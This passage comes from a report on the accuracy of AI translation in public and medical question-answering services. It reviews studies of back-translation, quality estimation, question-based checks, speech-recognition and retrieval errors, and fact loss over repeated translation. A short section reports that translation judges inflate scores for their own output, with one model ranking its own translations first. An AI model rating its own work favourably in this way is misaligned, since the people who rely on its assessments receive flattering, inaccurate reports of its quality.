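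| Tagalog | 0.941 | 68% |
| Korean | 0.940 | 22% |
| Chinese | 0.939 | 19% |
| Haitian Creole | 0.934 | 24% |

Agreement is high everywhere, but models that learned from similar texts can share mistakes. Medical Tagalog often borrows English words, so the 68% is not necessarily a fault. Anyaegbuna and colleagues found no sign that borrowing inflated the scores for the two low-resource languages. They did not test whether a Tagalog speaker with little English understands the borrowed words.

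No bilingual clinician read the translations. The team acknowledges that its scores could miss an invented dose or a change from "do not take" to "take", the errors a reviewer would most need to catch. The documents are public, so the models may have seen them during training, perhaps with their translations. To test this, the team shuffled the sentences and repeated the process. Most results did not change significantly, but Claude's Tagalog score fell by 6%.

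An earlier study by Brewster, Gonzalez, Khazanchi and colleagues (2024) looked directly for harmful errors in ChatGPT and Google Translate translations of instructions for families taking a child home from hospital. Anyaegbuna and colleagues report that both tools performed comparably to professional translators in Spanish and Portuguese but made significantly more clinically significant errors in Haitian Creole. They think newer models may have closed this gap. That is plausible, but the two studies used different documents and measured different things. A leaflet that scores 0.955 for overall similarity can still contain a dangerous sentence.

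The 2026 study is good evidence that these models rarely lose the general meaning of a standard leaflet. It did not cover consent forms, clinical notes or live answers. It also tested translation only out of English, whereas a pipeline must also translate the patient's question into English. Anyaegbuna and colleagues conclude that their data cannot support relaxing the requirement for human review.

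### Canada's translation tool for civil servants

Canada has tried to combine AI translation with professional review across its federal government. Its tool, GCtranslate, translates between English and French for federal employees. The project shows how a large institution divides work between software and reviewers. It provides little evidence of how accurate a multilingual chatbot would be, because GCtranslate is not a public chatbot and does not retrieve documents, and English and French have many more translators than most language pairs.

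The federal Translation Bureau trained GCtranslate on its own bilingual texts. By June 2026, public servants had used it to translate more than 300 million words, or over 800,000 pages, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). After a pilot in seven departments and agencies, the wider rollout began in April 2026 and is due to continue until March 2027. The government argues that staff can translate routine texts quickly and securely while professional translators concentrate on more complex work.

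Under the Office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, whether a translation must be reviewed depends on who will read it. The notice makes GCtranslate the default for routine internal translation, but a professional translator must review "high-impact" translations, such as those for ministers or the public. For everything else, the notice strongly recommends review. This is simpler to apply than the American rule, because an employee usually knows whether a text is for the public but may not recognise technical language. Its weakness is that an internal text can also affect someone's rights, for example if an official uses a machine-translated letter to decide a case.

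The Translation Bureau has been open about the tool's limits. Its introductory slides, *GCtraduction*, include one on caution and another with examples of errors. MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (November 2026) reported a large number of translation errors in the tool's first six months. Even a very accurate tool would produce many errors at this scale, so the number alone does not show that the tool is poor or that the review system failed. Showing that would require knowing how many errors reached the public after a professional had supposedly reviewed the text.

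The main worry of the union, the Canadian Association of Professional Employees, is who will do the reviewing. The Canadian Press reported that the bureau plans to cut 339 positions over five years. Capital Current's *Federal push toward AI translation threatens French and jobs for public servants* reports that the bureau has more than 1,300 employees, so the cuts would amount to roughly a quarter of its staff. The union says more than 90% of federal translation is from English into French. If quality falls, French speakers will be affected most, which the union calls a "two-tier system".

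The government replies that the reductions will come from retirements and resignations and will include administrative and management positions. It attributes them to falling demand, as departments turn to free online tools or buy their own AI, and says the bureau will adjust if demand rises. But demand for traditional translation can fall without reducing the need for review. If civil servants produce far more machine translations than translators ever produced by hand, there could be a lot to review even if only a small share of the texts are high-impact.

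### Answers that cannot wait

A civil servant can usually wait a day for a translator, but someone talking to a chatbot expects an answer in seconds. If a reviewer had to read every reply first, the service would be too slow to work as a chat.

One way around this is to review answers in advance. The service's staff write answers to the most common questions, and a bilingual reviewer compares each translated answer with its source passage. The service stores the approved version with the passage. When a user asks a question, the software only has to find the right answer and send it unchanged.

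The work can be manageable. Suppose Jugalbandi had prepared ten answers for each of its 171 government programmes. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each answer would need about 143 hours per language, or three and a half weeks of full-time work. When a programme's rules changed, someone would have to review only that programme's answers again.

A user can still receive an approved answer to the wrong question. A widow who asks about a scholarship for her daughter might receive the approved answer about a different scholarship. The service can reduce this risk by showing the approved question above the answer, in the user's language. The widow can then see that the question is not hers, even though she cannot check the English source. The approach works less well for questions that depend on personal circumstances, such as whether a patient can combine three particular medicines.

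For questions like these, a service can send only the high-stakes replies to a reviewer. The three conditions in the American rule could be a starting point for choosing them, although "technical language" describes much medical text. The service could answer a question about clinic opening hours immediately and hold a reply about a dose until a reviewer approves it. On Jugalbandi's version for women and girls facing harassment, almost every reply might be high-stakes, so sorting would save little work.

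Software would have to do the sorting, and it could make mistakes too. If a translation model turned a question about a medicine into one about a food, the English text would look harmless and the answer would go out without review. Sorting by the original question as well as the translation would catch some of these cases. A service could also send the answer first and have someone check it afterwards, as HHS allows in emergencies. But a farmer may have spread the urea before the correction arrives.

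The third option is to hand the conversation to a person. When the software detects that it should not answer, perhaps because no approved answer fits or the user describes an emergency, it connects the user to an interpreter or a bilingual staff member. That person should receive the user's original words or recording, because the English version may contain the error that caused the problem. American health organisations that must provide interpretation already have to offer a qualified interpreter, who can join by phone or video. A service that offers handover at night needs interpreters or bilingual staff available then.

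Users should also be able to tell whether someone who reads both languages has reviewed the answer they received. An industry standard for translation recommends two labels, "bilingually reviewed translation" and "unedited machine translation", according to MasterWord's *Section 1557 Checklist* (2025). A warning that a text may contain errors does not help readers find the errors, but it gives them a reason to ask for a person to check the text before they act on a dose or a deadline.

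### Languages with few reviewers

Some languages have too few qualified translators for any of these arrangements to work well. Anyaegbuna and colleagues argue that the American review requirement may unintentionally reduce access for speakers of these languages. A hospital that cannot find a Haitian Creole translator might just give the patient an English leaflet. The HHS letter's exception for emergencies does not cover a permanent shortage of translators.

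Supporters of review can reply that machine translation is no safer when translators are scarce. Speakers of low-resource languages have the most to gain from AI translation, but they may face more errors, as the 2024 hospital study found for Haitian Creole. Waiving review only for them would leave them less protected than Spanish speakers, for whom the tools work better and reviewers are easier to find.

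Whether an unreviewed answer is better than none depends on what the person would do without it. A patient who cannot read a vaccination clinic's opening hours may miss the vaccination, while a wrong opening time would lead to a wasted trip. For an insulin dose, a wrong answer stated confidently could be worse than no answer, particularly if the patient would otherwise phone a nurse.

Relay interpretation can sometimes help when nobody speaks both languages. One interpreter translates the patient's words into an intermediate language, and a second translates them into the doctor's. The American rule recognises this practice, which speakers of some indigenous languages rely on. Like a translation pipeline, relay interpretation adds a step where meaning can change, but both interpreters can stop and ask what the speaker meant.

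A health service with a single Haitian Creole translator will still have to ration that person's time. The translator could approve common answers in advance, personally handle doses and consent forms, review other replies that automatic scores mark as suspicious, and check a sample of the rest afterwards.

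## The case for automatic translation checks

Unlike human reviewers, software can check every translated answer before the user sees it. A public service that sends out 50,000 answers a day would need more than 500 full-time bilingual reviewers if each answer took five minutes to check. Even texts that rarely change can need many reviewers. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, points out that a farm machinery manual in 20 languages may need 20 reviewers, each of whom understands the machine as well as the language. Software can translate such a manual within hours, so human review takes longer than the translation.

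Most automatic checks translate the text back, score it with a trained model or ask questions about it.

### Translating the answer back

Back-translation, the main test that Anyaegbuna and colleagues used on medical leaflets, needs only one more translation. In a translate-retrieve-translate pipeline, the service translates the Kannada answer back into English and compares the result with the English answer in its log. If the log has "four times per day" and the back-translation has "two times per day", one of the translations changed the meaning. Either a program or an employee who knows no Kannada can notice the difference.

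*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested how many errors a program can find this way. It translated 3,000 English versions of texts in Pali, an ancient Indian language, back into Pali and ranked them by how much of the original wording had disappeared. The riskiest 20% contained 67.1% of the errors that a panel had rated as major. A reviewer who checked only those 600 texts would have found 139 major errors and missed about 68, while a random 600 would have contained about 41. However, the sample deliberately included many high-risk translations, which made the errors easier to rank, so the method would probably do less well on ordinary texts.

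A language model can compare meanings instead of wording. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) prompts a model to score a back-translation from 0 to 100, assign it one of ten quality classes and list its errors. One class, "unreliable", is for texts that often preserve the meaning but contain critical mistranslations. A fluent leaflet with one wrong dose belongs in that class, although it might get a high score for overall meaning.

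### Scoring a translation without a reference

In quality estimation, a program reads the English answer and the Kannada translation together and produces a score, without needing a second translation. Developers usually train such programs, including the widely used CometKiwi, to predict bilingual people's ratings of translations. Developers can also ask a general language model for a score, but *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) reports that language models often do this less well than specially trained programs.

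Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues (2026), in *IndicQE-APE*, compared both kinds on nine language pairs. Six went from English into Indian languages, including Hindi and Telugu but not Kannada. They measured how closely each system's ranking of translations matched the human ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The larger of the two CometKiwi versions tested scored 0.671 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.623. Three small open models with about three billion parameters all scored below 0.3. A score of 0.67 is high enough to decide which translations a person should read first, but too low to decide that a particular one is safe.

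Scores for some languages are also well below the average. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.578 on translations from English into the six Indian languages, but only 0.255 on Telugu, the hardest pair for seven of the nine systems. This is partly because human raters gave the Telugu translations similar scores, which makes them harder to rank. The systems did better on translations into English from Estonian, Nepali and Sinhala, but users of services like Jugalbandi receive text translated out of English.

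Scores from different languages are not directly comparable either. Kanojia and colleagues describe a system's score for a translation x as

score(x) = a + b · quality(x)

where a and b can differ between languages. If a is higher for Telugu than for Hindi, a service that holds back every answer below 0.7 will let through Telugu answers that are worse than the Hindi ones it blocks. The service can set a separate threshold for each language, but to do that it needs human ratings in each. Such ratings can be slow to arrive. Rosenbaum, Siani and Kernerman (2026), in *MTQE.en-he*, released what they believe is the first public test set for English-to-Hebrew quality estimation, with 959 rated segments.

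### Asking questions about the translation

A single score does not tell an employee which part of an answer is wrong. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, developed a method that does, based on questions about the text. It has five steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the separate facts in the English source, and another model removes any that contradict it.
2. Llama 3, in its version with 70 billion parameters, writes questions about the source, guided by these facts.
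3. Llama answers the questions from the source.
4. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and Llama answers the same questions from that text.
5. A program compares the two answers to each question and averages the results.

For example, a translation of "Take Keflex 500 mg four times per day for seven days" could change "four times" to "two times", and the back-translation could preserve the mistake. This instruction for taking an antibiotic is adapted from a real hospital discharge note used in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023).

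| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the back-translation | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much Keflex should the patient take each time? | 500 mg | 500 mg | 1.00 |
| How often should the patient take it? | four times per day | two times per day | 0.75 |
| For how long? | seven days | seven days | 1.00 |

Anyone who reads the table can see that the translation has halved the daily dose. The average is less helpful because three of the four words in the second pair of answers match, so the translation still scores (1 + 0.75 + 1) / 3, or about 0.92.

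That score is high compared with those in the team's own tests. For ContraTICO, a set of COVID-19 texts in Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese, Ki and colleagues had GPT-4o add eight kinds of error to correct translations. Word overlap averaged 0.815 for translations with spelling mistakes and 0.496 for those with an altered meaning. AskQE separated harmless from serious errors well on average, but the Keflex translation would still have scored better than a typical translation with a spelling mistake. A service that uses AskQE should check each mismatched answer, especially if it contains a number, as well as the average score.

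The method did less well on real errors. BioMQM contains machine translations of biomedical texts in which professional translators marked the mistakes. Here the average overlap fell only from 0.736 for translations without errors to 0.688 for those with critical ones. Even when a translation had no errors, the two answers were identical only 43% of the time, because the same fact can be worded differently. The best version of AskQE had a correlation of 0.265 (on a scale from −1 to 1) with the human ratings. This was low, but higher than the three established methods the team compared it with.

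Ki and colleagues also simulated a decision to accept or reject each translation. AskQE agreed with the human ratings 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for a score that compares the source with the back-translation and 63.77% for xCOMET, a trained quality estimator. This lead may mean little, because a checker that accepted almost every translation would apparently have scored nearly as well. A much cruder rule, which rejected a translation only when about five answers failed to match, agreed with the ratings 74.19% of the time. That rule can rarely have rejected anything, since AskQE asked an average of only 3.4 questions per text.

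A check with three or four questions per text can also miss anything the questions don't cover. If the Keflex instruction also warned patients with a penicillin allergy to call a doctor, and no question covered the allergy, the translation could drop the warning without lowering the score. AskQE also had trouble with changes in intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small".

### Questions about whole paragraphs

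A translation can be correct sentence by sentence and still leave the reader confused about who did what. Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues therefore use question answering to evaluate whole paragraphs in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025). In their method, TREQA, a language model writes English questions about the original. It can read the competing translations first, so that it asks about points where they differ. A model then answers the questions from the original and from each translation, and a trained scorer rates how well the answers agree. TREQA needs no back-translation because the model reads the original directly.

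Fernandes and colleagues tested TREQA on passages from novels translated into English. It had to pick the translation that experts preferred, so guessing would be right half the time. The best version of TREQA was right 65.0% of the time when it could consult a human reference translation, compared with 62.2% for COMET, an established metric. Without a reference, the best version was right 57.8% of the time and xCOMET 55.6%. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a chatbot, because no human translation exists of the answer it has just written. On a second set of novels, asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to list the translation errors worked better than TREQA in all three languages.

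These are difficult literary passages, and the models date from 2024. TREQA also ranks competing translations, whereas a service usually has only one and must decide whether it is safe to send. When the prompt included the translations, the model sometimes repeated a translation's mistake in its question, or took the supposedly correct answer from the first translation. Fernandes and colleagues dealt with the second problem by regenerating the answers from the original text.

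### Telling the model which translations to trust

Quality scores can also help before the service writes an answer. Moon, Kim and Verma (2025), in *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system*, built QTT-RAG for services that translate retrieved passages into the user's language. Llama 3.1 8B rates each translated passage from 0 to 5 for meaning, grammar and fluency, and the system attaches these ratings without changing the passage. The model that writes the answer is instructed to rely first on passages originally written in the user's language, then on the best-rated translations.

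Moon and colleagues tested six models with 2.4 to 14 billion parameters. They compared QTT-RAG with a version of CrossRAG that translates passages into the user's language instead of English and adds no ratings. The table shows the percentage-point change on the three-character measure that Park and Lee used.

| Questions | Worst change | Best change | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, XOR-TyDi set | +0.4 | +4.0 | 6 of 6 |
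| Korean, MKQA set | +4.3 | +6.6 | 6 of 6 |
| Finnish, XOR-TyDi set | −4.7 | +5.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Chinese, MKQA set | −0.8 | +1.9 | 3 of 6 |

The small effect in Chinese makes sense, because only 5.0% of the retrieved passages needed translating, compared with 22.7% for the Korean MKQA questions. For Korean, attaching ratings to the passages also worked better than removing the lowest-rated ones. But QTT-RAG also instructed the model to prefer untranslated passages, and that instruction may account for some of the improvement.

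### When the second translation hides the error

Back-translation can raise false alarms, because the second translation can add its own mistakes. Ki and colleagues think that this is the main risk and that a good translation system is unlikely to hide an error in the original translation. A service could accept these false alarms, since an unnecessary review takes time but does not mislead the user.

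Oksanen's experiment shows that hidden errors can be a serious problem too. He took manuals in up to 26 languages from the farm machinery maker Kverneland Group and planted errors in the translations. One error changed a service interval from 30 hours to 300, another turned "switch off" into "switch on", and others weakened "must" to "should". He then trained EuroLLM, a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters, to translate the manuals back into English.

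The training made the model worse at exposing errors, even though its scores for translation quality rose. Its back-translations no longer showed many of the errors that the untrained version had revealed, especially the weakened obligations. A likely reason is that the same passages recur across manuals. In the two manuals used for testing, 69% and 42% of the passages also appeared word for word in the training manuals, so the model could learn the usual English sentence and produce it even when the translation it was given had a different meaning. A team that chose its back-translator by quality scores would have picked the version that exposed fewer errors.

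Oksanen also trained the same model to compare the English with the translation and report differences. It found most of the planted errors but was weak on units and on kinds of number changes it had not seen in training. A simple program that compared numbers and units caught those, though it also flagged harmless rewording. Most of the alerts Oksanen examined on real Finnish translations were false, and an employee who gets mostly false alerts may start to ignore them.

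The experiment used one small model and one company's manuals, and Oksanen calls it a proof of concept. A general system not trained on these manuals, such as Google Translate, may hide fewer errors. The result is still a warning for services with a small, fixed collection, such as the adviser for Bengali-speaking farmers, because training a translation model on that collection would seem an obvious improvement to their developers.

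### Checkers that share the translator's mistakes

A back-translation can also miss an error when the same model translates in both directions. If the model mistranslates the Kannada word for "above" as "below", it will use that word for "below" in the answer and turn it back into "below" in the check. The English texts will match, but the family will read the wrong income limit.

Models that judge translations also often favour their own work. In all 12 conditions tested in *MITRA-Swarm* (2026), a translation system's built-in judge rated the system's output 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than a separate judge did. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) argues that this bias is stronger in low-resource languages because each model uses a narrow set of phrases there, which makes it easier for the model to recognise and reward its own text. If so, a service's scores would be most inflated in the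 languages where it has the fewest people to correct them.

Not all models favor their own translations. In *DiscoX* (2025), OpenAI's o3 ranked its own translations first, while human experts ranked them third. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such preference. *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) found considerable bias in most models when they gave general ratings, and much less when they checked a translation against explicit rules. A service could write a rule that the Kannada answer must give the same dose, deadline and income limit as the English one, and use one model to translate and another to check the rule.

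A program can calculate the overall score from the errors a judge lists, and services should not rely on the judge's own arithmetic. In *MITRA-Swarm*, the judge's overall score did not match the errors it had listed for 96.4% of the texts, and the average difference was about 16 points.

### A perfect translation of an unsupported answer

All the checks on the final translation use the English answer as their reference, so they do not test whether that answer is correct. If the answer leaves out the income ceiling for a scholarship, the back-translation will still match it, and AskQE will not generate a question about the ceiling.

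Moon and colleagues found a similar problem in a system that Park and Lee had proposed, in which a language model rewrites translated passages to read better and fit the question. They examined 1,855 passages retrieved for 371 Korean questions. In 214 passages (11.5%), the rewriting added a name, place or date from the question that was missing from the original passage. One user asked when Gwisil Boksin, a seventh-century Korean general, died. The search returned a passage about the novelist Rumer Godden, who died on 8 November 1998. The rewritten passage gave this as the general's date of death, and the model repeated it in its answer.

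A flawless translation of that answer into any language would pass back-translation, quality estimation and AskQE. To catch the mistake, the service would have to keep the passage as it was before the rewriting and compare the answer with it.

### Whether people can use the results

Even an accurate check helps only if it leads someone to a better decision. Mehandru and colleagues tested this with 65 physicians in the United States who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions, along with Google Translate's Chinese versions, and decided which translations they would give to a patient. They first decided without help. Then 35 saw a back-translation of each sentence, and the other 30 saw a quality estimator's verdict, such as that the meaning was "consistent" with the source.

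Overall, the verdicts improved the physicians' decisions on a measure that rewards confident correct decisions and penalises confident wrong ones. Back-translation did not improve them, but it was much better at revealing dangerous translations. The table shows how many physicians made the right decision about four of the sentences.

| Instruction | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With quality estimation |
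|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure medicines to resume | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

The quality estimator gave its best rating to two of the nine translations that bilingual physicians considered a moderate risk or worse. Even so, the physicians who used it were more willing to rely on it in their work than those who used back-translation, with average confidence ratings of 2.6 and 1.6 out of 5. The estimator dates from 2021 and newer ones may miss fewer errors, but the study shows that the tool people trust more is not necessarily the one that catches the worst errors.

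Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, ran a similar test with 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish. Each participant saw 20 sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, half of them faulty, and decided whether each was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They then decided again with one of four kinds of help. Participants who saw a table of questions and answers produced by AskQE were right 76.5% of the time, compared with 71.6% for back-translation, 69.3% for a language model's written explanation, and 64.7% for highlighted errors. The difference between the AskQE table and back-translation was not statistically significant.

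The written explanations were persuasive even when wrong, leading people to abandon a correct decision in 13.3% of cases, compared with less than 8% for the AskQE table and back-translation. Yet participants rated the explanations just as helpful. With every other kind of help, people recognised good translations more reliably than bad ones, which is a problem because bad translations cause the harm.

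The physicians and the English speakers could all read the original text and were deciding whether to pass a translation on to someone else. Vijayalakshmi, the cook in Bangalore, is in the opposite position, because she understands the Kannada answer but not the English one. An English back-translation would be useless to her, and Ki and colleagues acknowledge that this method would not suit people like her. They suggest adapting the questions and giving explanations in the reader's language, but have not tested either.

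Highlighting might work better for her than it did in their study, where the English speakers saw highlighted words in Spanish, which they could not read. A Kannada speaker could read the highlighted words and see, for example, that the doubt concerns the income limit. She would still not know the correct limit, but she would know what to ask a village volunteer or an official.

The closest evidence on users who cannot read the sources comes from the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, which did not test feedback on translation quality. Visitors who knew no Spanish often relied on faulty translations because they had no other way to decide, not because they were sure the translations were right. After losing points because of a misleading translation, visitors were more likely to compare the English with the Spanish, but this did not help those who did not know Spanish well.

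A warning shown to the user is a weak safeguard until someone tests feedback on people who can read only the translation. The service can instead hold back an answer when the check shows that the doses do not match, and send it to a bilingual reviewer.

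## Where facts change between the source and the answer

Back-translating an answer can only reveal mistakes in its final translation. Before that step, the service may have mistranscribed the user's speech, mistranslated the question, found the wrong passage or written an answer that the passage does not support.

### Misheard words and wrong meanings

The Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP) supported five teams that built AI advisory services for small farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) report in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* that when Hindi speakers pronounced "mushroom" as "mushraum", the system transcribed it as "machchharon", a similar-sounding word for mosquitoes. The English query was therefore about mosquitoes, and the answer was irrelevant.

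Only the first step had failed, but the later steps worked from the wrong word. If the collection contains a passage on mosquitoes, the language model can write a clear answer that the passage fully supports, and the Hindi translation can be perfect, but the farmer asked a different question. A reviewer who compares the answer with the English query and the source passage will find nothing wrong, because the mistake can be found only by checking the original recording.

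A farmer who asked about mushrooms will probably notice if the answer is about mosquitoes. It is harder to notice when an answer confuses two pesticides, or "fifteen" with "fifty", because the answer is still about the expected subject.

The AIEP teams also had trouble with the Hindi word for paddy, or rice in the field, which people spell "dhaan" or "dhan". The system had the farmer's word, but Google's and Bhashini's translation models translated some of these spellings as "money". Collis and colleagues note that such words are common in farming but not in general uses of language technology.

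A service could catch some of these mistakes by repeating the question to the farmer before answering. Reading out the Hindi transcript would reveal the mistake about mosquitoes but not the one about money, because the transcript would still contain the farmer's own word. To catch that one, the service would have to translate the English query back into Hindi, and even that could fail if "money" was translated as "dhan".

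In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao (2026) measured how misheard words affect answers. A speech synthesiser read 3,000 English questions in American, Indian, Filipino and Nigerian accents. The speech recogniser Whisper transcribed them, and four retrieval systems answered from the transcripts. With the Nigerian accent, which Whisper transcribed least accurately, the systems scored 15% to 34% lower than with the original text.

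Garbled names caused most of the errors that speech input added. In the question set where the effect was strongest, 87% to 96% of the questions that a system got right from text but wrong from speech contained one. For example, Whisper turned the film title "Hanuman Patal Vijay" into "Honourable Peter Vijay", and the simplest system answered with the other film in the question. The names of pests and seed varieties probably matter just as much in a farmer's question. Real speech may also be harder to transcribe than the synthetic speech in Bao's test. Whisper's word error rate was 28.9% on 500 recordings of Nigerian speakers, compared with 17.1% on that question set.

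### Finding the wrong passage

A correctly translated question can still retrieve the wrong passage, particularly if the collection contains more than one language. Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) tested this on material meant to resemble a company's internal documents in *The Cross-Lingual Cost*. They took 390 laws and a set of travel pages from two United Arab Emirates government websites that publish everything in both Arabic and English, and kept one version of each document, chosen at random. They then generated about 3,600 questions from the documents, each in a randomly chosen language. Randomizing both languages let them separate the effect of language from that of a document's content.

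The table gives the results for the laws with two widely used embedding models. A search succeeded if at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer.

| Question | Document | Search succeeded, BGE-M3 | Search succeeded, Multilingual-E5 | Answer correct, BGE-M3 | Answer correct, Multilingual-E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 92% | 88% | 67% | 67% |
| Arabic | English | 89% | 51% | 68% | 38% |
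| English | Arabic | 56% | 41% | 30% | 22% |
| English | English | 86% | 88% | 68% | 70% |

When an Arabic speaker asked about a law stored in English, search performance barely declined with BGE-M3, but the search failed about half the time with Multilingual-E5. A service that has tested its search only in English would not know which of these results its users are getting.

The embedding models could match a question to a document in another language. When Amiraz and colleagues searched only the documents in the correct language, retrieval worked almost equally well for every combination of question and document language. The problem was ranking Arabic and English passages against each other. Their remedy, retrieving the ten best passages in each language instead of the 20 best overall, improved retrieval by about 3 to 5 points with BGE-M3 and about 20 points with Multilingual-E5. It did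 not significantly harm searches where the question and document were in the same language. They have not worked out how many passages to retrieve from each language when a collection has many languages or very uneven amounts of each.

A service whose documents are all in English avoids this problem. But a translate-retrieve-translate pipeline can create it if the collection also includes documents in the user's language, because the pipeline translates an Arabic question into English before searching. Judging by the table, this could lower BGE-M3's success rate from 92% to 56% for a question about an Arabic law. Amiraz and colleagues did not test translated questions, but a service could guard against the loss by searching with both versions of the question.

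### Mistakes in the draft

The language model can also make mistakes when it has the right passage. In the tests on laws, Qwen 2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, answered about a fifth of the questions wrongly even when one of its five passages contained the answer.

*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) examined the mistakes models make when the evidence is in several languages. Each question required two documents. For example, one question asked what government job was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in a film. One document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the other gives her job as chief of protocol. Claude Opus 4.6 sorted 2,500 answers from Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, by type of error. The main problems were wrong facts and imprecise answers, which were much more common than poor translation of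 the answer.

The language of the document containing the final answer mattered most. When it differed from the language of the question, the score for matching the reference answer fell by 8.5 points on average across the models tested. Changing the language of the other document lowered the score by only 0.8 points. These were short answers from direct systems. A pipeline with English documents should avoid most of this loss, because the model reads the question and the evidence in the same language.

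Models can also overlook a "not" in the question. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases after a question was negated. Asked "What is not the capital of Spain?", a model might still answer "Madrid". A farmer who asks which pesticide not to use on beans might get the name of the recommended one.

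### Numbers, dates and official terms in the final translation

Translation itself seems to preserve negation better. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that models kept it almost perfectly in most languages. Chinese appeared to be an exception, but in about 90% of the apparent failures from Chinese into English, the model had replaced a negated phrase with an equivalent word, such as "unclear" for "not clear".

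Other details do change, and some of the clearest examples come from translated exam questions. Researchers examine these closely because one wrong word can make a question unanswerable. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a law question about 200 acres of land. Partway through the Danish translation, the area becomes 200 hectares, about two and a half times as large. In the French translation of a medical question, a boy with breast growth becomes a female patient, which changes the diagnosis.

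Omitting a number in translation can do as much harm as getting it wrong. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) found a Chinese translation that dropped a quantity and so said every apartment in a building was vacant. This changed the correct answer from 40 vacant apartments to 500. None of the twelve models tested gave the expected answer, because the translation no longer contained the information they needed.

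Human translators make such mistakes too. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that translators of a set of maths problems changed a discount on "every second glass" to one on "each additional glass", and a Tuesday to a Thursday. If a sentence about an appointment or a payment contained an error like these, the user would have no reason to doubt it.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026) found only one earlier study that directly examined how language models translate numbers, and it covered only English and Chinese. *Cultivar* (2026), which tests translations of texts with local details, found that names accounted for more than half of all errors. Errors in numbers and units were concentrated in the Chinese and British texts.

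Official terms are also prone to error. *LaoBench* (2025) lists wrong terminology among the errors in Lao translations and reports that legal and administrative texts were among the most error-prone. A wrong term can matter even if the rest of the answer is right. If a service invents a Kannada name for a widow's pension, the applicant may ask for a scheme that the clerk has never heard of.

Newer models don't seem to handle quantities worse when a task isn't in English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Kimi 2.6 as agents on tasks involving things such as emails and calendars. They failed 9 to 17 percentage points more often in other languages than in English, but failures on quantities changed by less than 0.4 points. Nearly all the extra failures came from the wrong number of tool calls or unsatisfactory written replies. The benchmark recorded only the first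 check that each attempt failed, so it may have missed some wrong quantities. It also tested whether agents completed tasks, not whether a translated answer kept every figure.

How well a translation preserves the general meaning still depends heavily on the language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* describes a test in which models translated English texts through four other languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, passed 97% of the time with high-resource languages and 95.5% with Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Punjabi. In chains that included languages such as Hausa, Amharic, Quechua and Guarani, it passed 59% of the time, and the next-best model passed 32%.

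A text can pass even if some of its facts have changed. The scoring takes off 5 points for an error that changes the meaning and 25 for a critical one, and the pass mark is 80 out of 100, so a text with four errors that change the meaning could still pass.

### Facts after repeated translation

Some texts go through several translations, for example when a service answers from a machine-translated manual. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested an extreme case by having two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate 450 short English texts into another language and back 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged how many of the facts in each new English version the original supported.

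One news story reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs had fallen off and written off a car worth £50,000. After the story was translated into Thai and back twice, it still included the driver and the fine, but the car was only damaged. After ten rounds, the story reported that a bus had been fined $50,000.

The models preserved facts best in French, German and Dutch and worst in Thai, with Vietnamese and Chinese in between. For news stories, Llama's accuracy fell about four and a half times as steeply in Thai as in French, and Mistral's fell more than five times as steeply. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on less text in the languages where they lost more facts.

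Longer translation chains lost facts faster. By the tenth round, the accuracy score had fallen to 0.063 out of 1 when each round went through French and Thai, and to 0.054 when Chinese and German were added. Both chains reached 0.04 by the hundredth round, so almost all the loss happened in the first ten rounds.

An ordinary pipeline translates each answer only once and may use a much better model, so this result does not predict what happens there. The models also ran at their default settings, which allow some randomness in the choice of words. With almost no randomness, Llama's accuracy in French fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stabilized. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail also helped, and a service can easily make both changes.

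Reducing randomness also makes it easier to investigate a farmer's complaint about an answer, because the translation model is more likely to produce the same text again. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini, run with some randomness, produced many more different sentences under repeated translation than Google Translate, which nearly always translates the same sentence in the same way. They counted different wordings, not factual errors.

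### The chance that an answer arrives intact

A simple model gives a rough idea of how mistakes add up across the chain. Suppose that each step either preserves the facts or changes them, that failures at different steps are independent, and that later steps never repair earlier mistakes. The chance of an intact answer is then the product of the steps' success rates:

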